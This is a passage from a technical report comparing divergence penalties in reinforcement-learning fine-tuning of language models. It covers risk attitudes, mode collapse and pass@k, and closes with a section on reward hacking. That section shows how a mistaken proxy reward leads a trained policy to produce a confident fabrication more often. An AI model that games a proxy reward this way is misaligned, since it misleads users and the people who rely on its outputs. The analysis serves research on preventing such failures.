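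By Policy IIA, the odds between two actions are some function ψ of their difference in value. With three actions, the odds of the first against the second, times the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third. So ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. Value IIA then determines the value of the choice. Adding an action that is then chosen with probability p must raise this value by −β ln(1 − p), and summing these increases as actions are added one at a time gives the logarithm in the theorem.

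Value IIA is the weak point because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Pitis calls it "a strong assumption" on which much of the argument depends. If several options are equally good and the value of a choice is just the average value of its options, removing one does not change that value, whether its probability was a half or a tenth, so averaging violates the axiom. Someone who thinks a random choice is worth only its average therefore has no reason to accept Value IIA. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms assume choice is valuable and do not explain why.

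The theorem also concerns an entropy bonus and does not carry over directly to fine-tuning. Pitis adapts Policy IIA to a KL penalty by letting the odds between two answers also depend on their odds under π0, but gives no matching theorem. Under a KL penalty, having two answers with equal rewards instead of one adds nothing to V, so having a choice adds value only when it lets the policy move towards a better answer.

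Policy IIA does matter for the choice of divergence. Reverse KL is the only α-divergence under which the odds between two answers do not depend on the other possible answers. Under the rest, the odds depend on λ, which depends on the rewards of all the answers. Pitis tested this for the Tsallis entropies, a family that corresponds to α-divergences from a uniform reference policy. Pitis held two actions' values at 1 and 0, drew the other actions' values at random 500 times, and measured how much the log-odds between the first two varied. The log-odds stayed constant only for ordinary entropy, which corresponds to reverse KL.

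This property isn't always desirable. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase the same idea. An entropy bonus gives each response the same probability, so the ten paraphrases together get 91%. A KL penalty would instead keep the reference policy's split, so the problem depends on how π0 divides its probability between the two ideas.

Under the first axiom, the agent averages over chance because its reward is already a utility that includes any dislike of gambling. On this view, a developer who doesn't want the model to gamble should express that in the reward.

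### Curved rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues do something like this in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), where they apply a curve to the reward before training. Above a chosen threshold the curve is concave, so further improvements count for less and less. Below the threshold it is a steeper straight line, so bad scores count for more. With their best settings, a reward r becomes ln(1 + r) if it is positive and 2r if it is negative. In the test case, this lowers the gamble's average reward to 0.55 and the safe answer's reward to 0.69. With reverse KL and β = 1, the gamble's probability drops to 46%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers it to 34%, because an outcome of 0 then falls below the threshold.

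But the curve must be applied before the averaging. If a reward model has already reduced the gamble to its average score of 1, the curve turns that 1 into 0.69, the same as for the safe answer, and the probabilities stay equal. A reward model gives each answer one fixed score, so the experiments of Maura-Rivero and colleagues test how to combine two scores rather than how to treat a gamble. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and applied the curve only to the harmlessness score. A larger model compared the results with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it rated the new model's answers more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time.

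Removing the concave part lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. Removing the steeper slope for bad scores made the model dodge questions and severely reduced its helpfulness. So the benefit came mainly from the heavier penalty for harmful answers, and much less from the diminishing returns that economists associate with risk aversion.

### Pessimism about uncertain scores

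The distributional reward models of Hahami and colleagues, described in the section on wrong rewards, keep information that averaging loses. Their optimistic formula is the same as the one in control as inference and values the gamble at 1.43. Their pessimistic formula, −b ln E[e^(−r/b)], values it at 0.57 when b = 1.

The pessimistic formula includes three existing ways of combining several reward models. It approaches the average score as b grows and the lowest score as b approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. For other distributions, this variance rule can be very inaccurate. In the earlier example, eight of ten reward models score an answer at 4 and two score it at −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so at b = 0.25 the rule gives −5, far below the lowest score, whereas the exact formula never falls below that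 score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small groups of models, which provide too few scores to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

The source of the spread also matters. If users split evenly over an answer, ten well-trained reward models may all correctly predict an average reward of 1. Because their predictions match, a penalty on disagreement between them leaves the gamble's probability at 50%. To lower that probability, the reward model would have to predict the spread of users' reactions as well as their average. Reward models can also disagree about an answer whose true reward does not vary. Hahami and colleagues want the penalty to track this disagreement, which reflects ignorance and would shrink with more data.

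### Training on the worst outcomes

Training can also maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, instead of the overall average. With CVaR taken over the worst half of outcomes and a reverse KL penalty at β = 1, the gamble's probability in the test case falls to 27%.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In each training step, the model continues a batch of prompts and the program scores the results. Training uses the whole batch at first, so that the model sees enough good examples, then gradually drops the best-scoring continuations until only the worst remain. In one task, the models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the prompts with the most negative openings, GPT-2 reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared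 with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 before any fine-tuning. Scores varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 for the new method and 0.37 for RLHF. The new model was also slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 instead of 44.3 (lower is better). In a single run with GPT-J, the improvement in sentiment was smaller, with a score of −1.11 compared with −1.51 after RLHF.

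A medical adviser and a creative-writing assistant may need different degrees of caution, so one tail size may not suit both. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the tail size as an input, which a small network uses to adjust some of the model's parameters. In the main experiments, the model had only 70 million parameters. It was trained on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested on sizes in between. On a benchmark of harmful requests, its worst 20% of answers scored 8.54 for safety. A separate model trained for that tail scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90%, which is nearly the ordinary average, scored 5.57.

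These effects are large, but it's doubtful that they reflect risk aversion. In both projects, the relevant tail is that of the *regularized return*, r − β ln t, where r comes from a fixed classifier. Under the ordinary reverse KL optimum, this return equals V for every answer to a prompt, as the section on wrong rewards showed, so the worst tenth of answers has the same average return as all the answers. No policy can improve on this, because the average return of the worst answers never exceeds the overall average, which is at most V. So for a fixed reward, the policy that is best on average is also best for a tail of any size. This also holds for a tail that spans many prompts, because the policy reaches the maximum V on each prompt.

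In theory, the tail size should make no difference in these experiments. It can matter in practice because training stops short of the optimum, and because a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so extra practice on hard ones may help. Some of the results fit this explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary RLHF over all prompts, not just the hard ones, whereas a truly risk-averse policy would normally have a lower average score. Narrowing the training tail from 40% to 20% also raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76. Liu and colleagues measured the worst 80% of answers on the safety benchmark and found that the model trained for the worst 10% scored 9.14, while the one trained for the worst 90% scored 8.74. Their film-review task did show a trade-off, since the model trained for the worst 10% scored lower there (0.79 to 0.89), though the scores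 varied widely between runs.

Risk measures can also be applied to the penalty itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies a version of DPO that tracks the divergence from the reference model token by token. It replaces the average log-ratio between the two models at each token with a risk measure, such as CVaR, so that large departures count for more. "Nested" means that the measure applies at every step instead of once to the total. The method addresses the risk of drifting from the reference model, but not randomness outside the model, such as a coin toss.

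In their comparison on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the best version had a win rate of 55.7% after correcting for answer length, compared with 44.7% for plain DPO. The two token-by-token methods without a risk measure won 53.0% and 52.2%, so the risk measure accounts for about three points of the difference. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the paper lists GPT-4 as the opponent in one place but bases the evaluation on a much weaker open model in another, and the small models in this experiment would be unlikely to beat GPT-4.

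All of these methods aim at caution. Risk-seeking objectives also have deliberate uses, mainly to keep a model exploring, which the next section covers.

### How fine-tuned models choose between lotteries

Researchers can also ask a finished model directly which gamble it prefers. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) did this with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They began with a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, which includes a choice between $1,000 in cash and a 5% chance of $100,000. All six models showed an average tolerance for risk. Instructions to be bold or cautious changed the scores, especially those of the instruction-tuned models. One of these scored 22.7 without such instructions, 44.6 when told to be bold and 15.9 when told to be cautious.

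Wang and colleagues then had each model choose between many pairs of randomly generated lotteries, and fitted a wide range of utility functions to the choices. They checked how often the best-fitting function predicted choices they had held back, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% |
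| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model | 60.1% |

The instruction-tuned models behaved most like someone with a utility function. For the reasoning model, the best-fitting function predicted choices little better than guessing, so we can learn almost nothing from its shape about how the model chooses. Many of the best-fitting functions were not concave, so these models did not consistently show the risk aversion that textbooks assume in investors. Wang and colleagues found that further training on lottery choices gave models a particular risk attitude more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt did.

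This kind of preference is separate from anything the divergence imposes. When a model answers a lottery question, it writes "A" or "B", and during fine-tuning it learns which earns more reward. Suppose the reference policy writes each half of the time, A is the cautious option, and raters give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With β = 1, the model will choose A between 71% and 75% of the time under all four main divergences. If raters swap the rewards because they prefer the risky option, the model will choose B just as often. The raters' preference determines which option the model shifts toward, while the divergence and β affect only how far it shifts.

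The comparison by Wang and colleagues can't show what a penalty does, because the six models differ in their data, rewards and training methods at once. A model's stated preference also doesn't establish how it will act when the lottery is real. A chatbot might learn from its raters to recommend a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100. If developers then train it as a trading agent and reward it with its actual profits, the toss and the $50 are worth the same under the training objective, whichever divergence keeps the agent close to the chatbot.

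## Mode-seeking, mode-covering and the diversity of answers

Language models often lose variety during reinforcement learning. They settle on one style of solution, and given many attempts at a set of hard problems, they may solve fewer than before training. The terms "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering", often used to discuss this loss, come from the problem of fitting one distribution to another, and only part of the intuition carries over to a penalty. A popular explanation is that the reverse KL penalty is mode-seeking, and a popular remedy is to replace it with forward KL, which is supposed to be mode-covering.

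### Fitting one distribution to another

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. For a language model, it is a group of similar answers whose combined probability is high. Suppose a model has to imitate a source that writes "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half, but the model picks the first and second words independently. It can't match the source, so the best imitation depends on how we measure the mismatch.

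- Forward KL, KL(source‖model), is infinite if the model never writes a phrase that the source writes. The model with the lowest forward KL picks each word half of the time. It covers both cities, but half of its output is "New Angeles" or "Los York".
- Reverse KL, KL(model‖source), is infinite if the model ever writes a phrase that the source never writes. The models with the lowest reverse KL always write "New York" or always write "Los Angeles".

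*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines a fit as mode-seeking if it captures one of the target's modes and mode-covering if it captures all of them.

The difference disappears if the model can choose its second word based on the first. It can then copy the source exactly, and both divergences fall to zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show the same thing with a target that has several peaks. A single bell curve fitted to it is mode-seeking under one divergence and mode-covering under the other, but a distribution with a separate probability for each value matches the target well under either. A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, though it cannot represent every distribution.

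### A penalty is not a fitting criterion

A divergence can play two roles in fine-tuning. As a penalty, it measures how far π has moved from π0, and training subtracts it from the reward. As a fitting criterion, it measures how far π is from a target that already takes the reward into account, and training simply minimizes it. The usual target is

G(y) = π0(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) e^(r(y)/β),

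which is also the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty.

For reverse KL the two roles are equivalent. Since ln G = ln π0 + r/β − ln Z,

KL(π‖G) = KL(π‖π0) − (1/β) Σ π(y) r(y) + ln Z,

and multiplying by −β gives

**Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π0) = V − β KL(π‖G),**

where V = β ln Z is the best attainable score. In the example with the ordinary, bad and rare answers, the reference policy scores −0.06, which is V (0.126) minus its reverse KL divergence from the target (0.186). The identity holds for every policy, so it also holds for a model that cannot reach G. Such a model ends up with a reverse KL fit, and the warning about mode-seeking does apply to it.

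Forward KL has no such identity. Suppose that training with a forward KL penalty were the same as minimizing KL(h‖π) for some fixed target h. Adding a little probability to answer y changes the penalized objective at the rate r(y) + βπ0(y)/π(y), and it lowers KL(h‖π) at the rate h(y)/π(y). These two rates would have to agree for every policy, apart from a scale a and a constant c, which would require

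h(y) = aβπ0(y) + (a r(y) + c) π(y).

The target would then change whenever the policy changed, unless all rewards were equal. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a forward KL penalty doesn't necessarily behave like a forward KL fit.

The example shows how different the two can be. The table gives the rare answer's final probability at β = 1.

| Role of the divergence | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
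| penalty for leaving π0 | 17.7% | 67.9% |
| criterion for fitting π to G | 17.7% | 17.7% |

A forward KL penalty covers the reference policy's answers. It leaves each answer at least β/(β + d) of its reference probability, where d is how far its reward falls below the best. With β = 0.01, an answer whose reward is 1 below the best keeps at least about 1% of its reference probability. A reverse KL penalty with the same β would lower that answer's odds against the best one by a factor of about 10⁴³. But the forward penalty protects answers that score worse, and developers who want diversity usually want several answers that score well.

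### What determines which answers survive

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the type of KL matters less for coverage than the penalty strength, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Their main tool is the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the reverse KL optimum:

ln [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under π0 but their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model almost never gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a policy trained with a weak penalty in effect produces only one of them.

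If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under π0 for any β. A correct answer that the reference policy rarely gives therefore stays just as rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues state this for both forward and reverse KL. It holds for every f-divergence, because the optimal density ratio for a given prompt depends only on the reward.

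When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines whether the policy favors the more common answer or the better but rarer one. In one simulation, the two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference probabilities of about 1.7% and 0.26%. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.13, and the trained policy switched from favoring the more common answer at β = 0.15 to favoring the better one at β = 0.10.

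*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for whole strategies, such as different ways of solving a type of problem. It proves that under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength, a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next best concentrates nearly all of the probability on the best. The required gap depends heavily on the divergence. For two strategies that start out equally likely, the better one reaches 99% probability when the gap is 4.6 times β under reverse KL, 7.0 times β under Jensen–Shannon (scaled to the same curvature as the others) and 49 times β under forward KL. The choice between forward and reverse KL therefore matters, but at β = 0.001 a gap of 0.05 is enough to reach 99% under all three divergences.

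GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a good answer z that the reference policy gives often, and replaces the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β [ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)].

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so under reverse KL all answers above the threshold become equally likely.

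MARA was tested in three settings, always with the divergence as a penalty. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and earned a reward of 1 for either. With ordinary training at several penalty strengths, all but one of the runs produced a single number, usually 1, which the model already produced more often before training. Many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. Forward KL did not prevent the collapse, and MARA helped with both forward and reverse KL.

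This experiment supports the claim that changing the KL is not enough, but it fits the rest of the theory less well. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's proportions of 1s and 2s, so it neither eliminates nor favors the less common number. Yet a minority of runs settled on 2, the less common number. Those runs must have collapsed because of how training proceeded, not because of the objective's optimum. The title's phrase "designed to mode collapse" is therefore fair for unequal rewards and a weak penalty, but too strong for equal rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version, gives the type of penalty a larger role in shaping the target, but still concludes that both KLs tend to concentrate it.

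The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.0 functionally distinct answers before training, 3.9 after ordinary training with RLOO, 4.1 after MARA with a reverse KL penalty, and 4.6 after MARA with a forward KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result differs noticeably from the others. By one measure, the answers became more similar in meaning under every method. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, with about the same structural variety.

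### When answers are simply right or wrong

Many experiments on diversity use problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Without a divergence penalty, variety among correct answers doesn't affect the expected reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a policy that always repeats one correct answer and a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers both score 1, the maximum.

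A reverse KL penalty breaks the tie between policies that are always correct by favoring the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the reference policy π0. This is the *filtered model*, which is π0 with its incorrect answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the optimal policy approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. For β above zero, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). To reach 90% accuracy on a prompt, β must be about 0.23 if π0 is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half of the time. Dymetman therefore suggests setting a target accuracy and working out β from it.

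With only two possible rewards, there are only two density ratios, one for all correct answers and one for all incorrect ones, and the accuracy determines both. Every f-divergence therefore produces the same policy at a given accuracy on a given prompt. The choice of divergence can affect how the gains in accuracy are divided among prompts, but not the variety of correct answers at the optimum.

That division can vary widely. The next table uses a separate β for each divergence, chosen so that the success rate on a problem the reference policy solves half of the time rises to 99%. It then applies the same β to a problem the reference policy solves 1% of the time.

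| Divergence | β | Success on the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 0.02 | 98% |
| Hellinger | 0.08 | 98% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.14 | 97% |
| reverse KL | 0.22 | 50% |
| chi-squared | 0.51 | 3% |

The marginal penalty for amplifying an answer has an upper limit in the top three rows, so it hardly matters how rare a correct answer was. This is a theoretical reason to expect a low α to help on hard problems, but it assumes that training finds the rare correct answers.

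### Why more attempts can help less

The usual measure in these experiments is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a given k, this depends only on p, so a model that always gives the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k. Researchers nonetheless treat a high pass@k at large k as a sign of diversity.

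Average pass@k falls because the model stops solving some problems altogether. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, while average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

No exact optimum behaves like this on the training problems. Under every f-divergence penalty, correct answers have a density ratio of at least 1, so neither the success rate nor pass@k at any k falls on any of these problems. If pass@k drops below that of the starting model, the cause must be the limits of the model, how training proceeds, or how the model generalizes to new problems. Two recent analyses examine the first two causes.

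Dymetman considers a model that cannot represent the filtered model. In a toy example, the model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. The starting policy is correct 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained policy gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 combined, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gives 97% to 000 alone.

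This is mode-seeking in the original sense, and a forward KL fit to the filtered model avoids it. But that fit is correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting policy, so it keeps the variety but gives up most of the gain in accuracy. Full-size language models can look back at every earlier token, and Dymetman presents their collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The example also explains a loss of variety better than a falling pass@k, since the collapsed policy is almost always right. To lower pass@k, the habit would have to spread to problems on which it fails, which is plausible when one set of parameters serves all problems.

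The other analysis blames the way training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow gradient ascent on expected reward when each outcome has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, but the commoner one has a larger p and therefore pulls ahead.

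The effect is gradual. If a policy starts with two correct answers at probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a 50% chance of a wrong one, the equation implies that the more common correct answer's share of all correct answers rises from 60% to 83% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. As errors become rare, *a* shrinks towards zero and the drift slows.

Sinha and colleagues' equation has no penalty term, although they say that the result holds regardless of KL regularization. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum has the original 60:40 split, so the penalty opposes the drift, but only weakly if β is small. Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm settled on one region, while theirs found all four and ended about one-ninth as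 far from the intended distribution. In four dimensions, the distance was only 29% smaller. The method requires a way to tell when two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy on a grid and much harder for essays.

### Experiments that fit a model to a target

The clearest test of mode-seeking and mode-covering uses the divergence to fit a model to a target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* takes the filtered model as the target and varies α, on the same scale as in this report, from 0 (forward KL) to 0.999 (almost reverse KL). It fine-tunes DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Training used 10,000 problems and testing another 200.

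The results followed the classical intuition. High values of α gave the best pass@1, similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Setting α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of any method tested and still improved pass@1. The main baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the group. The GRPO model did much better than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model caught up by 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times. Models that used a wider range of lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

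These results do not show that a reverse KL *penalty* reduces diversity, because the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty by default. One GRPO run with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) kept most of the starting model's coverage. Only three problems became unsolvable after that run, the same number as with α = 0.25. That fits the view of GX-Chen and colleagues that penalty strength matters a great deal, although α = 0.25 still did better overall. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, and the experiments do not show whether α works by changing the path of training or the best policy that the model can represent.

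Research on learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers also uses divergences in both roles, as a penalty and as a fitting objective. GX-Chen and colleagues recount that work from 2023 replaced the reverse KL penalty in direct preference optimization with other f-divergences, largely out of concern that reverse KL reduces diversity. *f-PO* (2024) instead uses an f-divergence to fit the model to the optimal policy, and reports its best benchmark results with an α-divergence. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* aims to strengthen mode-seeking rather than increase coverage, citing evidence that mode-seeking training often performs better.

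More recent proposals try to get both benefits. *APO* (Wang, 2025) starts near a forward KL fit and moves towards reverse KL only while the model is improving and its confidence is well calibrated. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL fitting and approximates a forward KL fit instead.

### Forward KL as rehearsal

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that the divergence matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark it had trained for, on Spider, which uses different databases, and on mathematics. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

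| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on the training task, and neither matched the untrained model's pass@16. They differed greatly on other tasks, where the model trained with reverse KL had forgotten a good deal and the model trained with forward KL had not.

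But the bottom two rows do not use their divergences as ordinary penalties. Li and colleagues first sampled the starting model's answers and set aside the problems it solved at least six times out of eight. On these, training ignored the reward and only kept the model close to stored correct answers from the starting model. On all other problems, training used the reward with no penalty. The forward KL term then trains the model to imitate its earlier successes, which Li and colleagues call a rehearsal mechanism. It is a fitting criterion whose target is something like the filtered model.

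So the comparison changes more than the direction of the KL, and the runs with intermediate α-divergences suggest that the other changes matter. As the divergence moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Bird rose from 69.1% to 69.8%, 70.4% and finally 71.6% with forward KL. If only the divergence mattered, reverse KL should have scored below 69.1%, but it reached 71.8%. The trend among the rehearsal runs is decent evidence that the divergence has some effect when everything else is fixed, while the gap between those runs and the reverse KL baseline is much weaker evidence.

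The amount of rehearsal also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon term to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. One would expect this trade-off from any stronger anchor.

The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k in mathematics depended on the model. The Llama model's average fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and to 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward KL. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is stronger at mathematics, rose under every method, from 65.4% to between 67.7% and 70.7%.

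### Where the results conflict

Lambert describes a seemingly opposite result about forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes a forward KL, tends to erase old abilities, while reinforcement learning, which minimizes a reverse KL, tends to preserve them. The two findings are compatible because the targets differ. Minimizing a forward KL trains the model to give probability to everything in its target. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target is the new task, and the probability needed to cover it comes partly from old abilities. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the target is the model's old answers, so covering them preserves what the model already knew.

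Results for mathematics are also mixed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, compared penalties for leaving a fixed reference model and found that reverse KL beat forward KL with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL did significantly better, but its reference was a rough stand-in that the researchers built from the current policy to protect unlikely but useful tokens. They argue that forward KL only stops the model from dropping tokens that are plausible under the stand-in, whereas reverse KL forces the model to imitate an imperfect reference. If they are right, the better direction depends on how good the reference is, and neither result is much evidence about the other's setting.

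An experiment may also have used a different divergence from the one it reports. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's standard penalty, which is meant to be reverse KL, may in practice have estimated forward KL.

Some methods with an f-divergence in their name use it for neither of these purposes. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) builds its training objective from an estimate of the divergence between distributions that the reward defines. It reports better results than GRPO in mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, but doesn't try to identify a best divergence. Its gains aren't evidence for or against any penalty.

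### Openly risk-seeking training

If a risk attitude drives diversity, training with an explicit one should change pass@k. *RSPO* (2025) treats ordinary training as risk-neutral because it maximizes the average reward. It treats pass@k and max@k (the highest reward among k answers) as risk-seeking because they count only the best of several tries, and it proposes training on these measures directly.

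When rewards are only right or wrong, every increasing utility function u over rewards ranks policies the same way accuracy does. A policy with success rate p has expected utility u(0) + p [u(1) − u(0)], which is a straight line in p. Pass@k can rank policies differently because it applies a curve, 1 − (1 − p)^k, to each problem's success rate before averaging over problems. This curve is concave, so for a given average accuracy, pass@k is higher when success is spread evenly across problems. A policy that solves each of two problems half the time has the same pass@1 as one that always solves the first and never the second, but its pass@16 is nearly 100% instead of 50%.

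The slope of the curve is the weight training gives to a small improvement on a problem. The table includes GRPO and an exponential version, κ ln E[e^(r/κ)] with κ = 0.25, computed separately for each problem. Yao and colleagues show that GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

| Objective for each problem | Weight at p = 1% | at 10% | at 50% | at 90% |
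|---|---|---|---|---|
| average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 3.3 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| exponential, κ = 0.25 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

All three alternatives put more weight on hard problems than the plain average does, but GRPO's weight rises again on problems the model has almost mastered. Pass@16 has the opposite weakness, since it stops training on a problem long before the first answer is reliable. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most pass@k methods share this weakness and that it can hold back pass@1. It also argues that pretrained models start with such sharply peaked policies that they need risk-seeking training to explore beyond them. *RSPO* points out that when one answer in a batch succeeds, training on pass@k can also reinforce the failures sampled with it.

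The Lean experiments in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* included a version of GRPO that trained directly on pass@k, with no KL penalty. It increased coverage over the starting model and left pass@1 about the same. Explicit risk seeking therefore had the predicted effect, though fitting the filtered model with α = 0.25 did better on both measures.

The exponential version has the same formula as V, but V applies it to the reference policy's rewards, not the trained policy's. Adding a KL penalty is therefore not the same as this kind of risk-seeking training.

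Even explicit risk seeking does not change the ideal policy when rewards are fixed, because always giving the best answer to each problem maximizes the average reward, pass@k and max@k. The objectives lead to different policies only when a model cannot do equally well on every problem, or when training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so the gain in coverage on Lean must come from those limits.

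## Reward hacking and the upper tail of reward

Suppose the rare answer's reward of 3 is a mistake and the other two rewards are correct. The rare answer might be a confident fabrication of a kind that the raters hardly saw, with a true reward of −3. Training uses only the *proxy reward*, the possibly mistaken score from the reward model, so it makes the fabrication more common. With β = 1, the optimal policies give these results.

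| Divergence | Probability of the rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| none (reference policy) | 1% | −0.12 |
| forward KL | 67.9% | −2.06 |
| Hellinger | 63.9% | −1.94 |
| reverse KL | 17.7% | −0.56 |
| chi-squared | 4.1% | −0.13 |

Much of this gap disappears when the four policies are compared at the same proxy reward. At a proxy reward of 0.502, their true rewards range from −0.62 (forward KL) to −0.50 (chi-squared).

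The choice of divergence matters more when there is a good alternative. In the variant where the middle answer earns 1 instead of −1, policies with a proxy reward of 0.63 have true rewards of −0.42 under forward KL, −0.37 under Hellinger, −0.27 under reverse KL and 0.04 under chi-squared. The reference policy has a true reward of 0.06.

A larger mistake also changes the order of the divergences. The next table shows the original example at β = 1 with a higher proxy reward for the rare answer.

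| Proxy reward | forward KL | Hellinger | reverse KL | chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.9% | 63.9% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 7.0% |
| 12 | 91.8% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 13.0% |

Reverse KL overtakes forward KL because its density ratio is exponential in the reward. Under chi-squared the ratio is linear, and the fabrication would need a proxy reward of 100 before the policy gave no other answer.

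### How heavy a tail each penalty can bear

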